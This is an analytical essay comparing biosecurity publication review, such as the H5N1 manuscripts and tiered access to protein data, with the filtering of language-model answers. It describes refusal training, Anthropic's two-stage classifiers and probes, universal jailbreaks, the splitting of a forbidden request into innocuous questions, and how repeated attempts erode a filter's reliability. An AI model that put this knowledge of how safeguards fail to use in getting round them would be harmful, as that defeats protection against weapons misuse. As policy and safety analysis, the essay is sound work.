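# Publication control and AI models that answer on demand: where the comparison with dual-use research oversight holds and fails

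## How dangerous papers are reviewed and how AI models produce answers

Dual-use research of concern is legitimate life-science research whose knowledge or products someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. Most examples involve pathogens. An experiment that helps health officials prepare for an epidemic can also help someone start one. Over the past two decades, governments, funding agencies, universities and journals, especially in the United States, have developed ways to identify such research and decide how to handle it. One is publication control, which means deciding, before a fixed text or dataset appears, whether to publish it, redact it, restrict who can read it or withhold it.

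Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have a related problem. Their models can answer questions about biology and chemistry in some depth, and a few of those answers could help someone build a weapon. The developers therefore practice per-query gatekeeping, which means deciding for each request whether the model may answer it. Some people in AI policy treat the biological precedent as a guide to this newer task, and others think it is misleading. Their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how risky manuscripts and risky questions are handled.

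### The 2004 report and the advisory board

The American system goes back largely to the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a report that a committee of the National Research Council published in 2004. Laws from 2001 and 2002 already regulated who could possess certain dangerous pathogens, and older rules on genetic engineering protected laboratory workers and their surroundings from accidents. But the committee found no body anywhere, national or international, with the authority to look at a proposed experiment in advance and ask whether its potential for misuse outweighed its benefits. It proposed such a review for seven classes of "experiments of concern", those that would:

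1. make a vaccine ineffective;
2. give a microbe resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
3. make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
4. make a pathogen spread more easily;
5. change the range of hosts that a pathogen can infect;
6. help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection;
7. enable someone to turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

The committee wanted informed scientists and physicians to discuss such work before anyone started it or, if it was already complete, before anyone published it in full detail. It limited itself to microbes and to dangers it considered plausible, and it expected the list to grow.

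The committee chose institutional biosafety committees, local panels that already reviewed genetic-engineering work at universities and some companies, to make the first check. A researcher would mark on the usual form whether a project fell into one of the seven classes. The local panel would clear the project or pass it up to a national committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, and NIH's director might have the final word. The committee wanted checks to start this early because, by the time a researcher submits a paper, colleagues may have heard much of its content in conversation or at conferences.

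At the publication stage, the committee wanted scientists and journals to govern themselves, without formal government regulation. It endorsed a 1985 presidential directive under which the results of fundamental research stay unrestricted as far as possible and the government classifies anything it must control. The committee opposed a looser category of "sensitive but unclassified" biology. It thought vague rules would frighten researchers away from biodefense, which it considered a greater danger than the occasional publication of a harmful result.

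The report also proposed a standing advisory board of scientists and security experts, which the government created as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). Its members took their oaths at a June 2005 meeting, and the agenda included a talk on the experiments of concern (NSABB, 2005). Two years later the board defined dual-use research of concern, in terms that later policies adapted, and proposed a way to oversee it. According to *Why Has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the proposal had still not received an official response in late 2011.

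Journals meanwhile used their own judgment. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) describes a 2005 case in which the federal health department urged the editors of the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* to hold back an accepted paper analyzing a possible attack on the US milk supply. The journal published it anyway and argued in an editorial that open inquiry makes the public safer.

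### The H5N1 papers

In the fall of 2011, *Science* was considering a paper on H5N1 avian influenza, or bird flu, by the virologist Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and *Nature* was considering one by the virologist Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 rarely infects people and does not pass easily between them, but about 60 percent of those with known infections had died. Some scientists dispute that figure because it leaves out anyone who fell ill and never saw a doctor. Both teams had produced viruses that traveled through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers commonly use to model human transmission. Before these experiments, nobody knew whether H5N1 could acquire that ability in mammals.

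NIH had funded the work, and the US government asked the board to review the two manuscripts. The board could only advise and had no legal authority to stop the papers or order changes (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) includes the official statements from the following months. On December 20, 2011, NIH announced that the board wanted the general conclusions published without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board also wanted the authors to explain the work's public-health purpose and their safety precautions. The health department agreed and sent these requests to the authors and editors as non-binding recommendations. All 23 board members had voted for redaction,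 Holtcamp reports, and the journals went along with it, though *Science* did so on the condition that the government produce a written plan for getting the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them.

At the end of January the board's members set out their reasons in *Science*. They admitted that the risk was hard to assess because it depended on the intentions and abilities of people who might wish to do harm, and on how well the public could cope. But they judged the potential harm unusually large and greater than the benefit of publishing everything. They thought the finding that H5N1 could adapt to mammals was a valuable warning that could be published without the methods. They called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences.

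By then, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues had voluntarily paused experiments that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They announced on January 20 that the pause would last 60 days, but it lasted about a year.

On February 16 and 17, the World Health Organization brought together 22 people in Geneva, including the researchers and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating, and had them read the full and redacted versions under strict security. The group concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers, given how urgently health agencies needed the findings. Some participants observed that neither team had used novel methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the editors had removed. Laboratories in many countries had a legitimate use for the details, but no one had a way to send the information to all of them while keeping it confidential.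 No one had settled who would qualify for access or which organization would decide. The group preferred full disclosure, after a review of laboratory safety and a plan for explaining the studies to the public.

The US government then asked the board to review the papers again. On March 29 and 30, its members read revised manuscripts, talked to the authors, and considered unpublished data on the virus in the field and a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once he had made several scientific clarifications.

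The majority no longer believed that the papers would enable misuse in the near term. The revised manuscripts did not appear to describe a virus that was both highly pathogenic and transmissible through the air, and the majority added that information enabling anyone to build such a virus should be left out. New field data had also persuaded them that knowledge of particular mutations might improve surveillance. They worried, too, that other countries might cooperate less in preparing for a pandemic if the United States seemed to be withholding health information. The six dissenters considered Fouchier's revised paper "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted the benefits, because mutations that arise in a laboratory may not be the ones that arise in nature and existing surveillance was too weak to catch a dangerous strain in time.

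How much the new evidence explains the reversal is debatable. Kenneth Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that the board could not make redaction work because there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and no agency was willing to take the job. The written findings are consistent with both explanations. In them, the majority sets out its changed reading of the data, and the entire board, including the dissenters, calls for a secure way to share sensitive results. Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, complained that the board had "kicked the can down the road" on the policy questions, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*.

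NIH's director accepted the advice in April. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (Collins, 2012), he noted that the Dutch government was still conducting its own review of Fouchier's work. Kawaoka's paper appeared on May 2, 2012, and Fouchier's on June 22, according to the timeline from the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council.

### Oversight moves toward the start of research

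The board had urged the government to identify risky projects early, before manuscripts were written. The government issued a policy to do this on March 29, 2012, the day the board's second H5N1 meeting opened. The policy (United States Government, 2012) required federal agencies to review their current and proposed projects, including progress reports, and identify those that combined any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins with any of seven experimental effects, such as greater transmissibility. If a project met the definition of dual-use research of concern, the agency would work out a risk mitigation plan with the researcher or institution. The plan might change the experiment's design, tighten security, or specify how and where the researchers would communicate their results. If these measures were not enough, the agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work, or refuse or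 end the funding. Epstein notes that these rules would have identified the H5N1 projects at the proposal stage.

Research that might create a pandemic pathogen soon got a separate, stricter review. In 2013 the health department began requiring certain H5N1 experiments to be reviewed above the level of the funding agency. Among other criteria, the virus had to be one that could also arise through natural evolution, and there had to be no safer way to answer the same question. In 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The department ended its part of the pause in December 2017, when it adopted a broader review framework. It reviewed only four proposals under that framework in seven years. It approved two with changes, funded part of the third and turned down the fourth.

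That number is strangely small. In a survey of biosafety professionals that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 responses reported research at the respondent's institution that might have fallen under the framework, though several of those 63 may have come from the same institution. Even so, either the respondents misunderstood the category or most of the relevant research never reached the reviewers, and Epstein finds neither possibility reassuring.

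In May 2024 the White House merged the separate rules into a single policy. It distinguished Category 1, a widened version of the older dual-use category, from Category 2, which covers pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The procedure in United States Government (2024) shows how much of the reviewing happens before there are any results:

- The researcher makes a first assessment and flags a possible problem when applying for money.
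- The agency judges the scientific merit of the proposal and, if it is considering funding, notifies the research institution.
- A review body at the institution, with at least five members, checks the classification, weighs risks against benefits and drafts a mitigation plan that also covers communication of the results.
- The agency then decides whether the benefits justify the risks. For Category 2 it first sends the proposal to a panel at department level.

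These experiments may not begin until the agency has approved the plan. If a project later falls into either category, the researcher has to stop and go through the assessment. The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but an executive order rescinded it one day earlier (National Academies, *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research*, 2025). A new policy replaced it in July 2026.

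All these rules worked mainly through public funding. Epstein stresses that neither the 2024 policy nor its predecessors covered privately funded research, and that the government would need new regulations or a new law to do so. Among publicly funded projects, the share that needs closer review seems small. Holtcamp describes an NIH screening of 3,444 annual progress summaries that flagged 2.9 percent for dual-use potential. Another screening, of 734 research registrations, flagged 1.6 percent as possibly of concern, and closer examination found none whose data or products anyone could readily use to harm the public.

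Journals come at the end of this sequence and have the fewest formal duties. When researchers surveyed 400 life-science journals, 155 replied, and only 7.7 percent of those had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term "dual-use". An editor who sees a problem can ask for advice, request cuts or reject the paper. The editor also has a finished text to read and can take weeks over it.

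### How a model composes an answer

A language model processes text in small units called tokens, each a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and fixed rules for calculating with them. In training, a program runs the model over enormous quantities of text. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training lowers the average of −log *p*(*xₜ* | *x₁*, …, *xₜ₋₁*), where *xₜ* is the token at position *t* and the others are the tokens before it. After trillions of such steps, the weights hold a great deal of information about grammar, facts, styles of argument and laboratory practice, because all of these help predict text.

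Answering a question uses the same calculation. The model takes the user's request, along with any instructions from the developer and the earlier conversation, and computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A 500-word answer takes several hundred rounds. Many current models generate a long stretch of intermediate reasoning in the same way before answering.

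A model's answer does not exist until the model generates it. The model can reproduce some passages word for word, especially ones that occurred often in its training data, and with a search tool it can fetch and quote a web page. Otherwise it has no documents to consult. An explanation that appeared in hundreds of textbooks has affected a great many weights, which are also used for unrelated subjects. A person who asks the same question twice may get two different texts, and a small change in the question may change the answer's order, detail and vocabulary. An editor therefore has no stored paragraph to redact once for all readers.

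### What happens to a risky request

Developers put several safeguards around this process, the innermost of which is refusal training. After the main training, they train the model further on examples of requests and suitable responses, and on ratings of its own answers, until it is likely to refuse certain requests. The model therefore generates a refusal token by token, like any other text. It can apply what it learned from the examples to wordings that were not in them, though not with perfect reliability.

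Classifiers are separate AI systems that read requests or answers and flag or block the dangerous ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a set that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, built to guard against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company trains them on artificial examples based on a "constitution", a written set of rules about what content is acceptable.

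When someone asks an AI model about a dangerous pathogen, the classifier first assesses the question alone. If the question passes, the model starts to write, but it may decline because of its refusal training. If it answers, the classifier checks the growing text in batches and can stop the answer partway through. It always checks the text together with the question, because a sentence that seems harmless alone may look different beside the request that produced it.

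Checking every exchange carefully would take a lot of computing power, so Cunningham and colleagues use two classifiers. The first uses little computing power and screens all traffic. It sends anything suspicious to the second, which is more accurate but uses more computing power. Because a flag from the first classifier leads only to a second check, the system can tolerate many false positives (harmless requests flagged by mistake) at that stage. In one version, the first classifier passed on about a tenth of the traffic.

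In the latest version, the stage that needs less compute is a linear probe, which uses numbers the model has already computed while writing. At each token, the probe multiplies each of these internal values, ψ, by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful: *p* = σ(*W*·ψ + *b*). Here *W* is the list of weights, *b* is the constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. A single odd token could distort this score, so during training the researchers average it over a window of consecutive tokens. The stage that needs more compute combines a probe with a separate classifier model.

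The developer has to choose the score at which the system intervenes. A lower threshold stops more dangerous answers but also more harmless ones. The developer also chooses whether the system blocks the exchange or uses a fallback, which passes the request to a less capable model. With a fallback, the user still gets a reply, but a less expert one.

For the last safeguard, developers keep records of flagged exchanges and look for patterns across an account over time, such as a series of questions that each seem innocuous alone. They can then warn the user, restrict the account or ban it. These steps may come too late to prevent a particular answer, but they can prevent later ones.

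People who want the blocked answers try to get past these safeguards. A jailbreak is any input that gets a model to give an answer its safeguards are meant to block, whatever the technique. Many jailbreaks work for one question and fail on the next. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which Cunningham and colleagues define as strategies that consistently get past the safeguards on a majority of the test questions in a given field. Someone who has found one can ask the model many questions without having to find a new jailbreak each time.

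## The case for reviewing AI outputs like dual-use research

Reviewers of dangerous biology and developers of language models are trying to prevent the same harm, but the reviewers started about twenty years earlier. They have worked out which experimental effects deserve attention and how to weigh a finding's benefits against its risks. In 2025 researchers also found a way to share sensitive details selectively, which the H5N1 reviewers had wanted but lacked. People who favor borrowing from biology think AI developers can use most of this work, even though they would be reviewing chatbot answers instead of manuscripts.

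### Seven criteria, restated for language models

Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), two researchers at the French research center CEA-Saclay, make the most literal version of the proposal. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, they argue that governments and developers should treat research on powerful language models as dual-use research of concern. They suggest looking for a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm, since having a bad use isn't enough to qualify. Kitchen knives, for example, account for at least half of knife crime, yet it would be strange to blame the manufacturer.

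Grinbaum and Adomaitis chose biology over nuclear technology as the model for oversight because building a nuclear weapon takes a government's effort and rare materials that international bodies monitor. Small teams can adapt a language model cheaply, much as standardized genetic parts let amateurs do synthetic biology. Grinbaum and Adomaitis argue that AI systems can be compared with pathogens even though only pathogens exist in nature, because the engineered H5N1 viruses did not exist in nature either.

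They keep all seven categories that the American biosecurity advisory board adopted in 2007, which differ somewhat from the 2004 committee's list, and restate each one:

| The board's category | Restated for language models |
|---|---|
| Makes an agent or toxin more harmful | Produces persuasive disinformation and deepfakes, or strengthens cyberattacks |
| Disrupts immunity or weakens a vaccine | Develops faster than countermeasures such as fact-checking tools and watermarks |
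| Helps an agent resist treatment or escape detection | Behaves in ways that developers cannot predict, detect or reliably control |
| Makes an agent more stable or easier to spread | Disguises malicious code or intent, and generates text faster than people can keep it in check |
| Changes the range of hosts | Costs so little that many more people can misuse it |
| Makes a host population more susceptible | Makes people dependent on AI-generated content, so that abuse does more damage |
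| Creates a new agent or revives an extinct one | Gives rise to new kinds of harm, or automates known ones such as phishing |

Some of these translations are strained. The range of hosts, which concerns who can fall ill, is restated as the range of people who can attack. Several rows also describe every language model, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that the whole field qualifies. The categories were useful in biology because they picked out a small part of the research. A label that covers the whole field cannot help a developer decide which questions a model should refuse.

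The idea is stronger if developers borrow the board's method without trying to translate most of its wording. They would list in advance the few effects serious enough to justify a restriction, then check whether an answer contributes to any of them. For questions about pathogens, they could use the board's original wording, since an explanation of how to make a virus more transmissible is dangerous for the same reason in a journal and in a chat window.

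Grinbaum and Adomaitis's own recommendations mostly concern the model as a whole. They say developers should test it on standard benchmarks for deliberate abuse, have independent people probe it for unintended harm, and publish the results alongside it. Developers should also evaluate the training data and watermark generated text in a way that readers do not notice but anyone can detect with a little effort. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also want rules that divide responsibility among programmers, companies and users, because they think a developer's liability should have limits, like that of parents for their children. In the only recommendation that directly concerns refusals, they warn against overpolicing, arguing that broad filters make a model avoid important subjects and leave its language sterile.

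Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge that the American rules for biology made little lasting impression on science. The guidelines told scientists to consider "highly unlikely but still credible" scenarios across fourteen kinds of damage, which suited regulators and lawyers better than working biologists. Experts never agreed on how useful it was to make pathogens more dangerous in the laboratory. The benefits of a language model are even harder to assess, because nobody designed it for a particular purpose. Heavy rules could also discourage open-source work and shut out less established researchers. The biological rules relied on public money, whereas private companies in several countries build the leading language models. Grinbaum and Adomaitis still want the classification, partly for its symbolic and political value. That may be a good reason for a government to adopt it, but a developer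 deciding whether to block an answer needs a way to estimate what the answer would do.

### Whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined the publication of AI research after OpenAI had delayed the full release of its GPT-2 model. They noticed that both sides of the dispute over the delay had taken their arguments from computer security, where publishing a weakness usually helps people fix it. They doubted that this held for AI and set out the factors that determine whether it holds in any field.

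On the attacker's side, they begin with counterfactual possession, meaning whether an attacker would get the knowledge anyway, through independent discovery or from other attackers. If so, publication changes little. They reject the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing, and say researchers should instead make the decision they would want the whole field to follow.

The attacker must also be able to absorb and apply the knowledge, which depends on whether they read and understand the research and on how much money, equipment and further expertise they would need. Sometimes defensive knowledge is enough, as when a detector's design helps someone evade it.

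Together, these factors mean that people with moderate skill gain the most from a published finding. Someone with very little skill cannot use it, and someone as capable as its discoverer does not need it. Shevlane and Dafoe call the range between them the "Goldilocks zone". The zone extends up to very capable attackers if only a handful of scientists could have had the insight, and down to novices if the researchers release a tool that works without further effort.

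Defenders may also have the knowledge already, or be unable to use it. If it is new to them, the benefit depends on how many people then start looking for a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard that solution is to spread. Shevlane and Dafoe count only these effects on security, so a finding that comes out badly in their analysis may still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

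When someone finds a flaw in widely used software, it makes sense to warn the vendor, wait for the patch and then publish. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, because software contains a constant supply of flaws and they are easier to find than scientific discoveries.

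Some findings would help someone make a virus for which there is no vaccine. These are harder to discover independently, so publishing them helps attackers more. Vaccination, the main way publication could lead to protection, isn't available, and even if someone developed a vaccine, health services would have to deliver it to millions of people one at a time. The finding might still help with surveillance, which was part of the argument for publishing the H5N1 papers. But unless a treatment is within reach, attackers probably gain more than defenders.

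Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively placed much AI research closer to research on biological viruses than to research on software flaws. Criminals had already used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. That fraud exploits people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which a software update can't fix.

A model's answer is harder to assess because some of the factors no longer have a single value. An editor can estimate counterfactual possession once for all the potential attackers who might read a paper, but a model's answer goes to one person. The same paragraph adds nothing for a virologist who could have written it but may add a good deal for a student, and the developer often cannot tell which of them is asking.

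The ability to absorb the knowledge also varies, because a model, unlike a paper, can explain a passage again in simpler terms and answer questions about it. How much a person can use therefore depends partly on the length of the conversation, and the lower edge of the Goldilocks zone moves down to include people who could not have understood a journal article. The combined content of twenty answers may matter more than whether any one of them is sufficient for an attack.

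The factors on the defender's side vary less with who is asking, and some, such as whether a vaccine exists, don't vary at all. But publication also alerts defenders. Health agencies will read an alarming result in *Nature*, whereas if a model gives the same information to an attacker, no one else learns of it, except perhaps the developer from its records. For a subject with no good defense, the security case for withholding an answer is therefore stronger than the case for withholding a paper.

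A developer can still use the framework by applying it to a category of questions and to everyone likely to ask them. Shevlane and Dafoe's rule about deciding for the whole field also supports setting a policy for the category instead of judging each answer in isolation. But that policy is based on an average over very different people, so it will be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

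### Tiered access to dangerous data

The best recent evidence that publication control can work comes from protein research. Scientists who want to test a new protein usually order the DNA that encodes it from a specialist company, whose software compares the order with known toxins and pathogens. In 2023 two Microsoft researchers, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, found that openly available AI design tools could rewrite a toxic protein so that this software no longer recognized it. When two large DNA companies tested thousands of rewritten versions, their screening missed them.

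The researchers told a few trusted people, then spent ten months working in confidence with DNA companies, biosecurity organizations and officials. They expanded the tests to 72 proteins and distributed improved software before publishing anything. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools* (2025) that the updates greatly improved detection of the versions most likely to still work. The researchers relied on computer predictions of the proteins' structure and did not manufacture the dangerous proteins to check.

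They then had to decide how much to publish. Some of the experts they consulted wanted everything public, and others wanted almost nothing. The reviewers at *Science* asked for details the team had withheld. Co-author Tessa Alexanian said on a Microsoft Research podcast that, for each kind of data, they considered whether publication would make harm easier than it already was for someone using the open tools, which is the test of counterfactual possession. They published whatever made no real difference and put the rest into three tiers: the rewritten sequences, the sequences together with the screening results, and the code.

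The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, controls access to this material. Horvitz describes the terms in Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology*. Applicants state their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the data. IBBIS can lift the restrictions if the risk subsides, another organization will take over if IBBIS closes, and an endowment pays for the work indefinitely. Alexanian added that rejected applicants get a list of reasons and can contest them.

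*Science* accepted the arrangement, and Horvitz believes it was the first leading journal to endorse tiered access for this purpose. Before publication, the protein researchers had settled who would hold the details, who could see them and who would decide, which nobody had done for the H5N1 papers. They have since used the arrangement again, with IBBIS holding the sensitive data from a second study. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested four updated screening programs against harder cases. Two performed robustly without further changes, and newer versions of the other two performed better.

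This case was favorable, however, because a remedy existed and only had to reach a limited number of companies. The problem therefore resembled a software flaw more than a virus without a vaccine. Wittmann recalled on the podcast that the companies had a first fix within a week or two, but that deciding what to publish took one and a half to two years. A developer could not spend that long on each answer, though it might on a policy.

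### What the workshop participants recommended

The protein project came up in April 2025 at a National Academies workshop on in silico research, which is done entirely by computation. Existing dual-use policies had focused on physical laboratories, and participants discussed how scientists should share computational results, models and tools.

James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of the DNA companies in the protein project, said the project's reviewers varied widely in their judgments, depending on their own tolerance for risk. The most cautious had outsized influence, he said, because the authors kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which builds AI models of proteins, reported that outside experts had agreed fairly easily about one of its models. He thought this might be because the company had told them to concentrate on concrete,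 immediate risks and set aside imagined ones. These are two anecdotes about different products, but they suggest that reviewers need agreed criteria before they start.

The participants did not vote on recommendations, but several ideas recurred. Many wanted openness to remain the default. One proposal was to let most work through quickly and review a project more closely only if it met a trigger, such as involving a model that could help increase a pathogen's virulence. One participant pointed out that scientists can release withheld work at any time but can never take back work they have released openly. The same applies to a model's answers, because a developer can relax a refusal later but cannot take back an answer the model has given.

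Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, argued for open access to low-risk biological AI tools and progressively stricter conditions for riskier ones. Its *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) develops this idea, setting out risk levels for tools, criteria for legitimate users and ways to verify them. The framework would extend tiered access from a stored dataset to software that produces new designs whenever someone runs it, which is much more like a chatbot.

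The workshop also exposed weaknesses in the older methods. Some developers ignore journals and post their models on their own websites. Computational work often moves faster than reviewers can. Nobody had settled who should define a legitimate user, and Yassif warned that small companies and academic groups could not afford to run managed access alone.

### Fixed categories for changing texts

Critics can object that all these methods need a fixed object, such as a manuscript or a dataset, and a model's answers change.

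Supporters can reply that biology reviewers have seldom relied on a fixed text. Under the 2012 American policy, officials often had to judge from a proposal whether the work could produce a more transmissible pathogen, regardless of how researchers later wrote it up. An AI developer can likewise define a category of forbidden help and apply it to new wordings. Anthropic already does something like this when it trains its classifiers from a written set of rules.

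The protein project supports the reply, because its altered sequences, like reworded text, may have remained as dangerous as the originals. Microsoft Research's *The Paraphrase Project* compares redesigning a protein to rewriting a sentence without changing its meaning. The original screening software failed because it relied too much on similarity to known sequences. "This is about what the sequence does, not just how it looks," Horvitz said. Updates made the software better at catching altered sequences.

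Even when the category is fixed, its members can be hard to recognize. The updated software still relies on similarity to known proteins, and Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues expect it to become less effective as design tools improve. Programs to predict what a sequence does are not ready for use. Wittmann said on the podcast that a person can look at a generated picture and decide whether a model should have produced it, but nobody can do that with a protein. He would therefore put more safeguards in the surrounding system and fewer in the model.

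Workshop participants also pointed out that harmless pieces can combine into something dangerous. If one paper explains how to get from A to B and a second explains how to get from B to C, a reviewer of the second has to consider whether anyone should be able to get from A to C. The reviewer can look up the first paper, but an AI developer has to make the same judgment across questions that one person may spread over several conversations or accounts. Each answer is usually easier to interpret than a protein sequence, because a question about a pathogen tends to make its subject plain unless the person asking disguises it.

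## The case that filtering answers is a different task from reviewing papers

A developer can take its list of forbidden subjects from biology, but it has to apply the list under conditions that journal editors don't face. The board that reviewed the H5N1 papers had two manuscripts, authors who answered its questions, and several months. A classifier works from one exchange, usually with a stranger, and has to flag or pass the answer while the model is still writing it. Skeptics of the biological precedent can argue that these differences make filtering a separate task, closer to computer security than to editing.

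| | Reviewing a paper | Filtering a model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| What is judged | A finished text or dataset | A meaning that many different texts can carry |
| Number of decisions | One per paper, or a few if the authors revise it | Up to billions a day |
| Time per decision | Weeks or months | The time the model takes to answer |
| What the judge knows | The full text, the authors and their institution | The request, the conversation and perhaps the account's history |
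| Whether someone is trying to defeat it | Rarely, since authors usually cooperate | Sometimes, and that person can keep trying |
| Whether an error can be corrected later | Editors can release a withheld paper but cannot recall a published one | The developer can change the filter for later requests but cannot recall an answer |

Most of these differences make the developer's job harder. Being able to correct a filter after a mistake makes it easier, and the main dispute is over how much this offsets the other differences.

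### Withholding a list that others can replace

A small drug-discovery company ran into the problem before chatbots were widely used. In 2020 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, of Raleigh, North Carolina, was invited to tell a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons how someone might misuse drug-design software. Its chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, tried the company's own program. In less than six hours on an ordinary computer, it generated 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including known chemical weapons and many new substances, some with a higher predicted toxicity than any known agent. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the two men wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line. They did not narrow the list further or make any of the molecules.

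Urbina, Ekins and two co-authors described the experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. They withheld the list and some details of the method, which they showed only to the reviewers. As Ekins recalled in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the Swiss government laboratory behind the conference approved the article before submission, and the editor and reviewers then removed more than the authors had. Publication took five months, and the journal released the article by accident before telling the authors.

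This careful publication control protected only one list. The company's program resembles software that anyone can download, so a person with a comparable generator and the skill to use it can make another list. The new list would probably contain different molecules, but it would be no safer. The program produced more than a hundred molecules a minute, far faster than any editor could review them.

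Most of the paper's recommendations concerned ethics guidelines, training and awareness, but a few would limit access to the generator. One was to check people's credentials before giving them access to models, data or code that they could easily misuse. Another was to keep the software behind an interface that the company controls, where it could limit who used the program and how many molecules each person generated at once. These limits are more like running a chatbot than editing a paper.

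The experiment is weaker evidence about weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past weapons programs, what was possible in theory had often failed in practice. She thought new controls might be premature until someone had shown that the software could readily lead to a weapon. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University replied that the speed of the search could still help a weapon maker. Nobody has tested the molecules, so the experiment cannot settle that disagreement. It does show that withholding a single output gives little protection when others can run similar software.

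### Judging a meaning

A language model can likewise express one dangerous explanation in an enormous number of ways. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, define a filter as a function that takes a text *x* and returns either the same text or a harmless replacement *x′*, such as a refusal:

*f*(*x*) = *x* if *x* is in *P*, and *x′* otherwise.

A journal editor reviewing a manuscript only has to decide whether that one text is permitted. An AI developer needs a rule that also works for texts nobody has written yet, and nobody can list all the permitted texts because whether a text is permitted depends on what it means.

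Under Rice's theorem, from 1953, no algorithm can correctly decide for every computer program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A filter that had to recognize every malicious program would therefore sometimes fail. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies only to idealized computers with unlimited memory, but they point out that makers of antivirus software have the same trouble in practice. The theorem does not cover explanations of laboratory work, which are not computer programs, and a proof about the worst case gives no estimate of how often a classifier will misjudge ordinary requests.

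Glukhov and colleagues also conclude that answers that are each permissible can combine into something impermissible. This weakens even a filter that judges every answer correctly. However, the person asking must already know what to ask and how the parts fit together, and many novices do not. Reviewers of research must also watch for harmless pieces that combine into something harmful, but most researchers mean no harm, whereas a chatbot user can choose each question so that it looks innocent.

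Because no filter can guarantee success, Glukhov and colleagues want developers to treat this as a computer security problem. Security engineers generally expect some attacks to get through, and they try to limit who can attack and how much damage follows. They also have to consider how often an attacker can try.

### A small chance of failure, repeated

Suppose that each attempt to obtain a forbidden answer succeeds with chance *p*, whatever happened on earlier attempts. One attempt fails with chance 1 − *p*, and *n* attempts all fail with chance (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

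1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose each attempt to get past the filter has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, a figure chosen only for illustration. After 10,000 attempts the chance of at least one success is 63 percent, and after about 46,000 it is 99 percent. At one attempt every ten seconds, 46,000 attempts take a little over five days. If the developer makes the filter ten times more reliable, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts, which take about 53 days.

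The same error rate would matter little at a journal. An editor who received ten dangerous manuscripts a year, and had a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing each one, would publish one by mistake about once every thousand years. Authors whose papers are rejected can try other journals, but they can't submit the same paper thousands of times.

A failure this rare is also easy to miss in testing. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, a developer who makes 1,000 attempts has a 90 percent chance of seeing none succeed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models process billions a day. Most of those requests are harmless, but even if only a tiny share were harmful, they would far outnumber the tests.

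Jones and colleagues propose a way to forecast rare failures. For each test request, they estimate the probability of a harmful answer, even if the model's answer was harmless. They take the ten requests with the highest probabilities and extrapolate to a much larger number of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. But they assumed that later requests would resemble the test requests, and an attacker who learns from failure will look for requests that are different.

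### The effect of banning accounts

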